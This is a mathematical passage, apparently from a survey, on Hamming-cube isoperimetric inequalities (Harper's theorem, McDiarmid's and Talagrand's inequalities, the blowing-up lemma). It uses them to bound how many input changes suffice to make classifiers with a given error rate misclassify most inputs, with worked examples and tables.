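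A simpler lower bound is good enough for most purposes. Let C(n, k) be the number of n-bit strings with exactly k ones. Suppose that A is as large as all the layers below layer k plus a fraction λ of layer k, with 0 ≤ λ < 1:

|A| = C(n, 0) + … + C(n, k − 1) + λ·C(n, k)

Then one flip adds a layer and carries the fraction over to the next one:

|N(A)| ≥ C(n, 0) + … + C(n, k) + λ·C(n, k + 1)

Harper's theorem reduces the proof to the case of the initial segment. That set consists of every layer below k and a set F of λ·C(n, k) strings in layer k. Its expansion consists of every layer up to k, plus the upper shadow of F, which is the set of strings formed by turning one 0 into a 1 in some member of F. We need the upper shadow to fill at least as large a fraction of layer k + 1 as F fills of layer k, which is the shadow inequality.

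The proof counts the edges from F to its upper shadow in two ways. Each string in F has n − k zeros, so there are (n − k)·|F| such edges. Each string in the shadow has k + 1 ones, so at most k + 1 of these edges end at it. The shadow therefore has at least |F|·(n − k)/(k + 1) strings. Since C(n, k + 1) is (n − k)/(k + 1) times C(n, k), the shadow makes up at least as large a fraction of the strings with k + 1 ones as F does of the strings with k ones.

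Jiang and Yehudayoff call this inequality the normalised matching property, and *Proving the optimality of the product construction for the intersection–union problem* (2026) calls it Sperner's bound. In *Vertex-isoperimetric stability in the hypercube* (2019), Przykucki and Roberts call it the local LYM inequality and combine it with Harper's theorem in the same way.

For 8 strings in four dimensions, layers 0 and 1 contain 5 strings, and the remaining 3 fill half of layer 2. So k = 2 and λ = 1/2, and the bound is 1 + 4 + 6 + 2 = 13. The true minimum is 14. The bound is too low because the strings 1100, 1010 and 1001 are half of layer 2, but their upper shadow is three quarters of layer 3.

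Repeating the step r times shows that the r-expansion of A is at least as large as all the layers below k + r plus a fraction λ of layer k + r. This simpler formula falls short of the true minimum by at most one layer, because both numbers lie between the sizes of the same two full balls. With 10,000 bits, the largest layer holds 0.8% of the cube, so the gap is at most 0.8% of the cube. If A is the error region, dividing the bound by 2^n gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk with r flips.

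Diochnos and colleagues reach the same formula by another route, starting from a 1967 inequality by Nigmatullin. It concerns the inner boundary, the members of A that have at least one neighbour outside A. For A of the size above, the inner boundary has at least

C(n, k − 1) + λ·(C(n, k) − C(n, k − 1))

strings. To turn this into a statement about expansion, Diochnos and colleagues apply it to N(A). A string that was already in A has all its neighbours in N(A), so it can't be on the inner boundary of N(A). Every string on that boundary must therefore be new, and the number of new strings is at least the size of the boundary. One can also go in the opposite direction. The inner boundary of A is the set of strings that the complement of A gains with one flip, so Nigmatullin's inequality follows from the layer-fraction inequality applied to the complement.

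### Other sets that expand as slowly

When |A| equals the size of a full ball, the ball is the only shape that attains the minimum, although its centre can be any string. Räty (2018), in *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem*, describes this as well known. At other sizes, several different shapes can attain the minimum. A ball without its centre is a simple example, since one flip fills the hole and expands the set to a full ball.

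A less obvious example uses two balls of the same radius. In four dimensions, the initial segment of 8 strings is the union of the balls of radius 1 around 0000 and 1000. Räty moves the second centre to 1100. The new union (0000, 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001, 1100, 1110 and 1101) also has 8 strings and also expands to 14, but it isn't a Hamming ball around any centre, even if we allow a partial outer layer.

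Aubrun and Szarek asked whether a set must be an initial segment, up to a relabelling of the cube, if both the set and its complement expand as slowly as possible at every distance. Räty's pair of balls has this property but is not such a segment, so the answer is no. Räty also classifies all the sets with this property. He shows that if a set has the smallest possible expansion after one flip, it also has the smallest possible expansion after any larger number of flips, which simplifies the search for worst cases.

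Keevash and Long study sets that expand almost as little as possible. Suppose A has the same size as a full ball, let M be the number of strings that the ball gains with one flip, and let δ be between 0 and 1. If A gains at most (1 + δ/(1000n))·M strings, then A is nearly a ball, and the number of strings in one but not the other is at most δ times the size of the ball's outermost layer.

The allowed excess of c/n is very small, but apart from the constant it can't be improved. Let n be odd and take the set of strings in which ones are in the majority among the first n − 2 bits. Membership doesn't depend on the last two bits. The set's boundary is only 1 + 1/n times as large as that of a ball of the same size, yet the set differs from every ball by about half a layer or more. For n = 10,001, its boundary is 0.01% larger than the minimum, and it differs from the nearest ball on at least 0.4%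 of the cube.

A set that differs more from the ball doesn't always have a larger boundary either. In five dimensions, the ball of radius 2 has 16 strings, and its boundary consists of the 10 other strings that one flip can reach. Keevash and Long replace the last D strings of this ball with the D strings that follow it in the order. For D = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new set's boundary has 12, 13, 12 and 13 strings.

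For sizes between full balls, Keevash and Long's theorem allows two families of near-optimal shapes instead of one. They knew of no proof of Harper's theorem without some form of compression, which at first seems to destroy all information about the original set. Their proof compresses the set in small steps, then works backwards to show that if the original set had a small boundary, every set in the sequence was close to an optimal one.

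Przykucki and Roberts treat much smaller sets. They show that if a set of C(n, k) strings has a neighbourhood of close to minimal size, then nearly all its strings lie at distance exactly k from a single string. The theorem requires k to be at most log n/(3 log log n), which for n = 10,000 allows only k = 1, and therefore sets of 10,000 strings. An error region containing 1% of the cube is far larger than that, so the results of Keevash and Long are the relevant ones for classifiers with a constant error rate.

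### Vertex boundary and edge boundary

Harper's 1966 theorem is about the vertex boundary, the set of strings outside A that have a neighbour in A. The edge boundary is the set of edges between A and the rest of the cube. A string outside A with five neighbours in A counts once in the vertex boundary and five times in the edge boundary. The two measures can rank the same sets in opposite orders, as they do for the sets of 8 strings in four dimensions.

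| Set | Edges leaving the set | Size after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cube x1 = 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Initial segment of the simplicial order | 12 | 14 |
| Exceptional set from the compression proof | 12 | 15 |
| Balls of radius 1 around 0000 and 1100 | 16 | 14 |

Among sets of 8 strings, the half-cube has the fewest edges leaving it but the largest vertex boundary. In general, a set A has at least |A|·log₂(2^n/|A|) edges leaving it. Subcubes, which are sets of strings with prescribed bits in some positions and any bits in the others, attain this minimum. For sizes that are not powers of 2, the first |A| strings in binary counting order are optimal. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) credits the sharp theorem to separate papers by Harper, Lindsey, Bernstein and Hart, and gives a short proof of the logarithmic bound by induction on the number of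 bits. Harper's paper on edges appeared in 1964, two years before his paper on vertices. Near-optimal sets are also easier to describe for edges than for vertices. According to *On the structure of subsets of the discrete cube with small edge boundary*, a set with l more edges leaving it than the minimum differs from an optimal set by at most a constant times l strings.

For an adversary, the vertex boundary is the right measure because it counts the strings from which some flip leads into the error region. The edge boundary measures the effect of a random flip. Suppose a classifier on 10,000-bit inputs is wrong on a half-cube. A random flip of a random input turns a correct answer into a mistake with probability 1 in 20,000, but an adversary who knows which bit to flip can cause a mistake on every correctly classified input. If the classifier is instead wrong on a ball of about the same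 size, a random flip causes a mistake about 0.4% of the time, roughly 80 times as often. The adversary, however, can cause a mistake with one flip on only about 0.8% of all inputs.

Recent work connects the two boundaries. For a string x in A, let h(x) be the number of single-bit flips that take x out of A, and let h(x) = 0 outside A. The sum of h(x)^β over all x with h(x) > 0 is the number of edges leaving A when β = 1 and the number of strings on the inner boundary when β = 0. Balls minimize this sum at β = 0 and subcubes minimize it at β = 1, so the question is at which β the best sets change from balls to subcubes.

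*On sharp isoperimetric inequalities on the hypercube* (2023) compares Hamming balls with half-cubes using the average of h^β over the cube, where h is the number of neighbours a string in the set has outside it, and 0 for strings not in the set. Take n even and a ball of radius n/2. Only strings in the outermost layer have neighbours outside the ball, and each has n/2 of them. This layer is about √(2/(πn)) of the cube, so the average of h^β is about (n/2)^β·√(2/(πn)). For a half-cube, the average is always 1/2. For every β below 1/2, the ball's average tends to 0 as n grows, so it is smaller than the half-cube's once n is large enough.

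Subcubes were already known to be optimal for β down to about 0.585. *Sharp isoperimetric inequalities on the Hamming cube near the critical exponent* (Durcik, Ivanisvili and Roos, 2024) extended this to 0.50057, and *Sharp isoperimetric inequalities on the Hamming cube II* (Durcik, Ivanisvili and colleagues, 2026) reached 1/2 with a partly computer-assisted proof. At β = 1/2, if A holds a fraction μ ≤ 1/2 of the cube, the average of √h is at least μ·√(log₂(1/μ)), with equality for subcubes. The average is therefore 0.5 for a half-cube, compared with about 0.53 for the initial segment of 8 strings in four dimensions, which is also half the cube.

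The 2026 theorem also raises the classical minimum number of edges leaving a set A by a factor of |A| divided by the size of its inner boundary, so a set with few strings on its boundary must have many edges leaving it. For a ball containing just under half of a 10,000-bit cube, about 1.6% of its strings are on the inner boundary. The theorem requires at least 63 times as many edges leaving the ball as leave the half-cube, and the ball has about 80 times as many.

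## Calculating how many bit flips suffice

For a classifier with a known error rate on uniformly random strings, the Hamming ball of the same probability gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk at every flip budget. The calculation needs only two numbers, the length n and the risk μ. Write B(k, λ) for the probability of all the layers below layer k together with a fraction λ of layer k:

B(k, λ) = 2^(−n) · [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, k − 1) + λ·C(n, k)]

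The procedure is then:

1. Measure μ by drawing uniformly random strings and counting how often h disagrees with c.
2. Find the k and λ for which B(k, λ) = μ.
3. Add the flip budget r to k and leave λ as it is.
4. Read off B(k + r, λ). The adversarial risk with r flips is at least this large.

For large n the binomial coefficients are too big to write out, but the cumulative binomial distribution in any statistics library gives the same sums.

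For n = 20 and an error rate of 1%, 10,486 of the 1,048,576 strings are wrong. Layers 0 to 4 hold 6,196 strings, and the remaining 4,290 fill 27.7% of layer 5, so k = 5 and λ = 0.277. Each flip moves the edge of the ball up by one layer.

| Flips | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risk at least (%) | 1.0 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 16.5 | 29.6 | 46.1 | 63.2 | 78.2 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

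Five flips are enough to reach half of the inputs, although the formula gives six because it undercounts the partly filled layer. In the simplicial order, the first 4,290 strings of layer 5 include all 3,876 that have a 1 in position 1, and five upward flips from those strings alone reach half of layer 10. Counting the whole initial segment exactly gives 52.3% of the cube after five flips. The formula is never off by more than one layer, so it overestimates the number of flips needed by at most one.

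The estimate of μ has to err on the low side because the bound holds for any error rate of at least μ. If 100 of 10,000 random strings are errors, the estimate is 1%, and a 95% lower confidence limit is about 0.84%. With 10,000-bit strings, using the lower limit only slightly raises the number of flips that suffice to reach an error from half of the inputs, from 117 to 120.

### Proof by induction on the number of flips

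Let E be the error region and E_r its r-expansion, whose probability is the adversarial risk with r flips. We want to show that this probability is at least B(k + r, λ).

For r = 0 the two are equal by the choice of k and λ. Now suppose the claim holds for some r, and let k′ and λ′ be the values for which E_r has probability exactly B(k′, λ′). The layer-fraction inequality, which follows from Harper's theorem, says that one more flip gives a set of probability at least B(k′ + 1, λ′). By assumption B(k′, λ′) ≥ B(k + r, λ), which means that either k′ is larger than k + r, or the two are equal and λ′ is at least λ. Adding 1 to both k′ and k + r changes neither condition, so

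B(k′ + 1, λ′) ≥ B(k + r + 1, λ)

and the claim holds for r + 1. If E_r is already the whole cube, there is nothing to prove.

Diochnos and colleagues prove the theorem by the same induction but skip the comparison between k′ and k + r. This comparison is necessary because E_r may be larger than the ball, and a larger set can gain fewer new strings. In four dimensions, allowing one flip adds 6 strings to a ball of 5 but only 4 to a ball of 11. The larger ball still ends up larger, with 15 strings compared with 11, and the induction relies on this total size.

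### A formula for every n

We can use the one-sided Chernoff bound to derive a formula that shows how the budget depends on n and μ, which the exact sums don't show. By this bound, the probability that a random string has n/2 − t or fewer ones is at most e^(−2t²/n).

Choose t so that this probability equals μ, which gives t = √(n ln(1/μ)/2). The strings with at most n/2 − t ones then make up no more than a share μ of the cube, so the error region is at least as large as this ball. After r flips, its expansion is at least as large as the ball whose edge is r layers higher. If r ≥ t, the edge has reached the middle layer and the ball contains at least half of the cube. To get to a higher target μ′, the edge has to move up by a further √(n ln(1/(1 − μ′))/2), so that the strings still outside have probability at most 1 − μ′. The total is

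r = √(n ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n ln(1/(1 − μ′))/2)

rounded up to a whole number. If the target is exactly one half, only the first term is needed. Putting μ′ = 1/2 into the full formula would add about 0.59√n flips for no reason.

The Chernoff bound overstates the tails of the binomial distribution, so this budget is larger than necessary. For large n, the central limit theorem gives the right constant. The weight of a random string is close to normal, so the edge of a ball of probability μ lies Φ⁻¹(μ) standard deviations, of √n/2 each, from the middle. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Moving the edge from μ to μ′ takes

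r ≈ (√n/2) · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ))

flips. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.326, and half of that is the 1.17 in the bound of 1.17√n. Diochnos and colleagues give these values for a classifier with 1% error:

| Goal | Direct calculation, n = 1,000 to 100,000 | Limit for large n | Every n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the risk to 50% | ≈ 1.17√n | < 1.17√n | < 1.52√n |
| Raise the risk to 99% | ≈ 2.34√n | < 2.34√n | < 3.04√n |
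| Robustness (average flips to a mistake) | ≈ 1.17√n | < 1.17√n | < 1.53√n |

The figure of 2.34 is twice the rounded 1.17. The limit itself is 2.326.

### When a few flips are a small share of the input

How impressive the result is depends heavily on n. The next table gives the number of flips needed to bring half of all inputs to a mistake, again starting from a 1% error rate.

| Bits | Layer formula | Limit | Bound for every n | Limit as a share of the bits |
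|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 5.2 | 7 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 37 | 36.8 | 48 | 3.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,164 | 1,163.2 | 1,518 | 0.12% |

With 20 bits, the theorem is of little practical interest. An adversary has to change about a quarter of the input to reach half of the strings, and must flip 11 bits, more than half of the input, to reach 99% of them. Two random 20-bit strings differ in only 10 positions on average, so even if only one string were wrong, about 75% of the cube would be within 11 flips of it.

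Changing 1,163 bits out of a million alters only about 0.12% of them, although it may still be a lot of work for an attacker. For n bits, the share is about 1.163/√n, so it drops below 5% at about 540 bits and below 1% at about 13,500.

### The average number of flips

Robustness follows from the adversarial risks at all budgets, because an input three flips from a mistake is still out of reach with 0, 1 and 2 flips, and so counts three times in the sum

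robustness = Σ (1 − adversarial risk with r flips), over r = 0, 1, 2, …

The phishing filter has risks of 12.5%, 50%, 87.5% and 100%, so its robustness is 0.875 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 1.5, as before. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove the same identity for other distances and distributions, with an integral in place of the sum.

Replacing each risk with its lower bound shows that robustness is at most the sum of 1 − B(k + r, λ). For 20 bits and a 1% error rate, the bound is 5.7 flips.

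For large n we can find the limit exactly when the error region is a ball. Let z = Φ⁻¹(μ). The edge of the ball is z standard deviations from the middle, and a random string is Z standard deviations from the middle, where Z is approximately standard normal. The string's distance from the ball is (√n/2)(Z − z) if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average is

(√n/2) · (φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z)))

where φ is the standard normal density. At μ = 1% this is 1.165√n. Since the ball is the slowest-growing region, no classifier with 1% error can have a higher robustness in the limit. At finite n, the layer formula gives about half a flip more.

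Diochnos and colleagues use simpler expressions. For every n and any μ up to 1/2, they show that the robustness is at most

√(n ln(1/μ)/2) + μ√(n/2)

which is the 1.53√n in their table. The first term bounds the distance from the middle layer to the edge of the ball. The second allows for strings that are already inside the ball, which are at distance 0 rather than at a negative distance. A result that Mahloujifar and colleagues proved for attacks on training data shows that the second term is unnecessary. Their argument uses McDiarmid's inequality and gives √(n ln(1/μ)/2) alone, or 1.52√n at 1% error.

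For large n, the corresponding bound of Diochnos and colleagues should read

−(Φ⁻¹(μ)/2)·√n + μ√(πn/8)

The printed version (Corollary 4.12 in the full paper, 4.7 in the conference version) lacks the minus sign, so for a 1% error rate it gives −1.16√n, a negative number of flips. With the sign restored, it gives 1.169√n, which agrees with the example directly below the corollary and is slightly above the exact 1.165√n.

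An adversary may not aim to make the classifier fail on every input. Mahloujifar and colleagues also define robustness for a target error, where the adversary changes only the inputs that need the fewest flips. If the misclassified inputs form a Hamming ball containing 1% of the hypercube, raising the total error to 50% takes about 0.38√n flips per input, averaged over all inputs. With 10,000 bits, that average is 38 flips, although the inputs in the attacked half that are farthest from the ball need about 116 each.

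### How much a lower error rate helps

Making the classifier more accurate increases the flips required, but slowly. The table gives the limit for several error rates.

| Error rate | To reach 50% | To reach 99% | Flips to reach 50% with 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64√n | 1.80√n | 65 |
| 1% | 1.16√n | 2.33√n | 117 |
| 0.1% | 1.55√n | 2.71√n | 155 |
| One in a million | 2.38√n | 3.54√n | 238 |
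| One in a billion | 3.00√n | 4.16√n | 300 |

Cutting the error rate μ from 1% to one in a million less than doubles the budget of bit flips, because √(n ln(1/μ)/2) grows only as the square root of ln(1/μ).

A classifier that is wrong on a single string has the smallest nonzero error rate, μ = 2^(−n). The general formula is loose in this case. It gives 0.589n flips, or 5,887 for 10,000 bits, while the true average is n/2, or 5,000.

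To see what it would take to withstand a fixed share of flipped bits, suppose we want fewer than half of all inputs to be within dn flips of a mistake, where d is a fraction such as 1%. By the bound for every n, this is impossible if dn ≥ √(n ln(1/μ)/2). Rearranging gives the condition

μ < e^(−2d²n)

For d = 1%, the error rate must be below 13.5% with 10,000 bits, below about 2 in a billion with 100,000 bits, and below about 10^(−87) with a million. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because an error region that isn't a ball expands faster. Checking it by random testing also becomes infeasible as the number of bits grows. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 2 in a billion, a tester would need to try about 1.5 billion random strings without finding an error, and no feasible sample could confirm the figure for a million bits.

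*Metric embeddings of cubes into dense subsets of cubes* (Karamanlis and Kravaris, 2026) states a version of this trade-off that covers nearly all inputs instead of half. If a set has probability at least e^(−ε²n/2), then all but at most e^(−ε²n/2) of the cube is within εn flips of it. For a Hamming ball, the worst case, half of the flips move the ball's edge to the middle of the cube, and the other half move it equally far past the middle. With 10,000 bits and ε = 5%, an error rate of 4 in a million puts all but about 4 in a million inputs within 500 flips of an error.

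An error rate that shrinks more slowly than exponentially in n therefore can't protect a classifier against an adversary who can flip a fixed share of the bits. Mahloujifar and colleagues state this asymptotically, writing o(n) for any quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. If the error rate μ is at least e^(−o(n)), then o(n) flips raise the adversarial risk to 1 − e^(−o(n)).

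Very small regions also grow multiplicatively at first. *Proving the optimality of the product construction* derives from Harper's theorem that a set of probability at most e^(−L) grows by a factor of at least 1 + √L/(2√n) with each flip, under conditions on n, L and the number of flips. For n = 100,000 and L = 400, the region grows by at least about 3.2% per flip for the first 197 flips. It starts at about 10^(−174) of the cube, so it is still negligible after many flips.

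### Common mistakes in using the bound

The formulas assume that μ is greater than 0, and a test that finds no errors doesn't show whether it is. If 10,000 random strings are all classified correctly, the usual statistical conclusion is that the error rate is probably below 0.03%. Putting this upper limit into the formula would be wrong, because the theorem needs a lower limit and the true rate might be far smaller than 0.03%, or zero. If the test instead finds one error in 10,000, the 95% lower confidence limit is about 5 in a million, and with 10,000-bit strings, 221 flips then suffice for half of the inputs.

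A classifier's robustness can also be far below the upper bound. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly on the strings that begin with seven zeros. Its error rate is 0.8%, and a random input is 3.5 flips from a mistake on average, whether n is 1,000 or a million. For the same error rate and n = 10,000, the bound is about 121 flips, so using it as an estimate of the classifier's robustness would overstate that robustness by a factor of about 35.

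The third mistake is to use the error rate in the formula to draw a conclusion about changed predictions. If the correct label is 1 on 1% of strings and the classifier always outputs 0, then half of all inputs are within 1.17√n flips of a misclassified string, but no number of flips changes the prediction.

For prediction changes, μ must be the share of strings that receive a particular output. With more than two labels, Mahloujifar and colleagues divide the labels into two groups and apply the bound to each. If no label covers more than 99% of the cube, the labels can be divided so that each group covers at least 1%. For large n, about 2.45√n flips are then enough to reach each group from at least 99.5% of inputs, so the adversary can change the prediction on at least 99% of inputs.

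## Extending the bound to biased bits and larger alphabets

Harper's theorem concerns the number of strings in a set, so it limits the risk only when all strings are equally likely. If the positions are independent, a bound of the same order, √n, holds for any bias of the bits and any alphabet size, because changing one position of a string changes its distance from the error region by at most 1.

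### McDiarmid's inequality and the average distance

Let f(x) be the Hamming distance from x to the error region E, and let the robustness m be the average of f over random inputs. Suppose y is a point of E closest to x, and x′ differs from x in one position. Then x′ differs from y in at most f(x) + 1 positions, so f(x′) ≤ f(x) + 1. Swapping x and x′ gives f(x) ≤ f(x′) + 1.

McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function with this property. If the n positions are independent, then for every t > 0

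Pr[f ≤ m − t] ≤ e^(−2t²/n)

and the same limit holds for Pr[f ≥ m + t]. Each position may take values in a set of its own, and the lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare warn against thinking only of {0,1}.

Now set t = m. The distance is 0 exactly on the error region, which has probability μ, so μ ≤ e^(−2m²/n). Taking logarithms and solving for m gives

m ≤ √(n ln(1/μ)/2)

For the phishing filter, with n = 4 and μ = 1/8, the bound is 2.04 flips and the true average is 1.5. *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension* (2018) uses the same distance function to study how random noise affects strings of biased bits.

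The proof of McDiarmid's inequality shows where independence comes in. Reveal the positions of x one at a time, and let mᵢ be the average of f given the first i positions. This starts at m and ends at f(x). Each step mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁ has average 0. Because the later positions don't depend on position i, a different value there shifts mᵢ by at most 1, so each step lies in an interval of length 1 once the earlier positions are known. By Hoeffding's lemma, a quantity D with average 0 in such an interval satisfies

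average of e^(λD) ≤ e^(λ²/8)

for every λ. Applying this to all n steps shows that the average of e^(λ(m − f)) is at most e^(nλ²/8). Whenever f ≤ m − t, the quantity e^(λ(m − f)) is at least e^(λt), so this happens with probability at most e^(nλ²/8 − λt). The choice λ = 4t/n gives e^(−2t²/n).

This bound is weaker than the one from Harper's theorem, but the ratio between them gets closer to 1 as the error rate falls.

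| Error rate | Average distance in Harper's worst case | McDiarmid bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20√n | 0.59√n |
| 10% | 0.66√n | 1.07√n |
| 1% | 1.17√n | 1.52√n |
| One in a million | 2.38√n | 2.63√n |

To bound the number of flips that suffice for a given share of the inputs, we need the other tail as well as the bound on the average. Reaching all but a share δ of the inputs takes at most √(n ln(1/δ)/2) flips more than the bound on the average. With 10,000 bits and a 1% error rate, at least half of the inputs are within 210 flips of a mistake and at least 99% are within 303. Harper's theorem gives 117 and about 233 for uniform bits, so the simpler argument gives looser bounds here than the comparison of averages suggests.

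### What counts as a position

The bound contains n and μ but not the probabilities of the individual symbols. A position can be a bit that equals 1 with probability 0.3, a letter, or a real number, and different positions can follow different distributions. The error rate must be measured under the same distribution that generates the inputs. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) state in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that if the error rate is constant and the positions are independent, an adversary can make a classifier err on nearly every input by changing about √n positions. Their examples include points distributed uniformly over [0,1]^n and points with independent normal coordinates.

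In these cases, one change can replace a coordinate with any other value, however far away. In an image, turning a black pixel white would count as one change, the same as a barely visible adjustment. The result therefore suits features for which any substitution is about equally easy for an adversary.

Larger alphabets also help with categorical features. Programmers often encode a feature with 50 possible values as 50 bits, exactly one of which is 1. Those bits depend on one another, so a bound for independent bits does not apply to them. Treating the feature as one position with 50 symbols avoids this problem, and replacing its value then counts as one change instead of two.

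We can also require the altered string to have positive probability. Strings of probability zero contribute nothing to μ, so removing them from E before measuring distances does not change the bound.

### Rare features and the Efron–Stein inequality

McDiarmid's inequality gives the same bound for biased bits as for fair ones. But if each bit is one with probability only 1%, most bits hardly vary, and the distance to the error region varies less than it would with fair bits.

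The Efron–Stein inequality makes this precise. It says that the variance of a function of independent variables is at most the sum, over all positions, of the average variance that remains when we fix every other position. Lugosi (2004), in *Concentration-of-measure inequalities*, a set of lecture notes, takes functions with bounded differences as the first application. Here, if only bit i varies, f takes at most two values, and they differ by at most 1. If the bit equals 1 with probability pᵢ, the remaining variance is at most pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so

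Var(f) ≤ V, where V = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

For fair bits, V = n/4. If each bit equals 1 with the same small probability p, V is close to np, and the standard deviation of the distance is at most about √(np).

Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's, turns this into a bound on the average. The probability that f = 0 is at most V/(V + m²), so m ≤ √(V(1/μ − 1)). This bound has the right dependence on p but a poor dependence on the error rate, because 1/μ grows much faster than log(1/μ) as μ shrinks. At 1% error, it improves on McDiarmid's bound only if p is below about 2.4%.

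Freedman's inequality, a version of Bernstein's inequality for sums built up step by step, gives a better result. The steps mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁ from the earlier proof have variance at most pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the inequality then says that

Pr[f ≤ m − t] ≤ e^(−t²/(2V + 2t/3))

Setting t = m again and writing L for ln(1/μ), we get

m ≤ L/3 + √(L²/9 + 2VL)

When V is large compared with L, this is close to √(2VL), which is exactly McDiarmid's bound for fair bits and about √(2np ln(1/μ)) when p is small.

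Suppose n = 10,000 and a classifier errs exactly on strings with unusually few ones, with the threshold set so that the error rate is 1%. The threshold is about 4,883 ones for p = 0.5, as before, and about 77 for p = 0.01. In both cases, a typical string is about 2.3 standard deviations above the threshold.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ones | 5,000 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 50 | 9.95 |
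| Flips from a typical string to the threshold | 116 | 23 |
| McDiarmid bound on the average | 152 | 152 |
| Efron–Stein and Cantelli bound | 497 | 99 |
| Freedman bound | 153 | 32 |

A threshold on the other side takes slightly more flips, because the number of ones has a longer upper tail when p is small. A classifier that errs on strings with at least 124 ones has an error rate of 1.1% and an average distance of about 24. The worst case for p = 0.01 and an error rate of 1% therefore lies between 24 and 32 flips.

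The 23 flips are a small fraction of the bits (0.23%) but a large fraction of the features present, since the attacker has to delete 23 of about 100. In the uniform case, 116 deletions remove only 2.3% of the ones.

The bits don't need to be equally rare. Since pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is at most pᵢ, V never exceeds the average number of ones. For messages that contain 200 different words on average, V is at most 200 whether the vocabulary has 10,000 words or a million. If words occurred independently, which they don't, and a filter had 1% error on such messages, they would be at most 45 changes from a mistake on average.

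A similar bound holds for larger alphabets. Distances are whole numbers, so f still takes at most two values when only one position varies. If the most common symbol has probability 1 − ε, with ε no more than 1/2, that position contributes at most ε(1 − ε) to V, however many other symbols there are.

### From the blowing-up lemma to Talagrand's inequality

Results of this kind were first used to prove limits on communication. Rudolf Ahlswede, Péter Gács and János Körner proved the blowing-up lemma in 1976 to study codes that send messages faster than a noisy channel can reliably carry them. The set of received strings that a decoder reads correctly may have a small probability, but by the lemma, if that probability is at least e^(−o(n)), then o(n) changes are enough to reach the set from nearly every string. Mahloujifar and colleagues later made the same asymptotic statement about classifiers,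 with the error region in place of the decoder's set.

According to *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012), the original proof was technical and relied on an isoperimetric inequality by Grigory Margulis. Katalin Marton replaced it with a short information-theoretic argument that also gives explicit bounds for every n. Marton compares the input distribution P with any other distribution Q on the same strings. If D is the relative entropy of Q with respect to P, a measure of how much they differ, one can pair a random string from P with a random string from Q so that the two differ in at most √(nD/2) positions on average.

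For a classifier, let Q be the distribution of its natural mistakes, which is P conditioned on E. Then D = ln(1/μ), and the number of changes is at most √(n ln(1/μ)/2), as before. Unlike the distance argument, the pairing also shows that the adversary can choose the altered inputs so that their distribution is exactly Q. A defender who sees only the altered inputs then cannot statistically distinguish them from natural mistakes.

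The lemma is still used for alphabets larger than two. In quantum error correction, each qubit may have no error or one of three Pauli errors, and the probabilities can vary between qubits. *A strong converse for stabilizer codes over Pauli channels* (Tomamichel, 2026) applies the lemma to the set of error patterns that the best decoder corrects. The proof, which Tomamichel credits to Anthropic's model Claude, shows that a large class of quantum codes fails almost completely above a certain transmission rate.

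McDiarmid's 1989 inequality covers functions other than distances and lets some positions matter more than others. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, trace the Hamming-distance result back to work from 1980 and 1986 in which it was implicit, and note that its order, √(n ln(1/(μδ))) changes for all but a share δ of inputs, is the best possible. If changing position i costs αᵢ, the average cost of reaching a mistake is at most

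√(Σαᵢ² · ln(1/μ)/2)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 positions have weight 10 and the rest have weight 1. At 1% error, the bound on the average total weight of the changed positions is 214, compared with 152 when every position has weight 1.

These costs have to be the same for every input, but in practice removing a feature might be easy in one program but break another. Talagrand's *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* (1994) allows the costs to depend on the input. For each input x, we can choose any costs whose squares add up to n. Talagrand's inequality then bounds the share of inputs for which every route to a mistake costs at least t√n by e^(−t²/4)/μ. With 10,000 positions and a 1% error rate, at least half of the inputs can become mistakes at a cost of 460 or less. McDiarmid's inequality gives 211 for fixed costs with the same sum of squares, so letting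 the costs vary by input roughly doubles the bound.

The inequality doesn't cover impossible changes, because their infinite weight makes the sum of squares infinite. Talagrand proves the inequality by induction on the number of positions and doubts that the step-by-step method behind McDiarmid's inequality could give the same result.

### Exact results for three or more symbols

When each position has more than two possible symbols, Hamming balls can expand faster than other sets of the same size. The smallest example has two positions and the symbols a, b and c. Changing at most one symbol in aa, ab, ba or bb can produce every string except cc, so these four strings expand to eight. A partial Hamming ball of four strings consists of a centre, such as aa, and three of its four neighbours. With centre aa, it must contain either all three strings that begin with a or all three that end with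 a, so it expands to all nine strings.

The set that did better consists of the strings that avoid c. More generally, we can divide the alphabet into two groups and take all strings with at most r symbols from the second group. If the first group contains a single symbol, this is an ordinary Hamming ball. These sets expand most slowly when the two groups are equally large, because the number of symbols from the second group then varies most. For strings of 10,000 uniformly random symbols, the table gives the approximate number of changes needed to get from a typical string to a set containing 1% of all strings.

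| Symbols in the alphabet | Hamming ball | Most even division |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 116 | 116 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 |
| 4 | 101 | 116 |
| 26 | 45 | 116 |
| 256 | 15 | 116 |

With 256 symbols, a random string agrees with the centre of the ball in only about 39 positions, and about 15 more agreements put it inside the region. If we instead divide the symbols into two groups of 128, each position acts as a fair bit. Changing the symbol can flip that bit, so the distances are the same as on the Boolean hypercube. *Treewidth of generalized Hamming graph, bipartite Kneser graph and generalized Petersen graph* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same translation into bits for a different problem.

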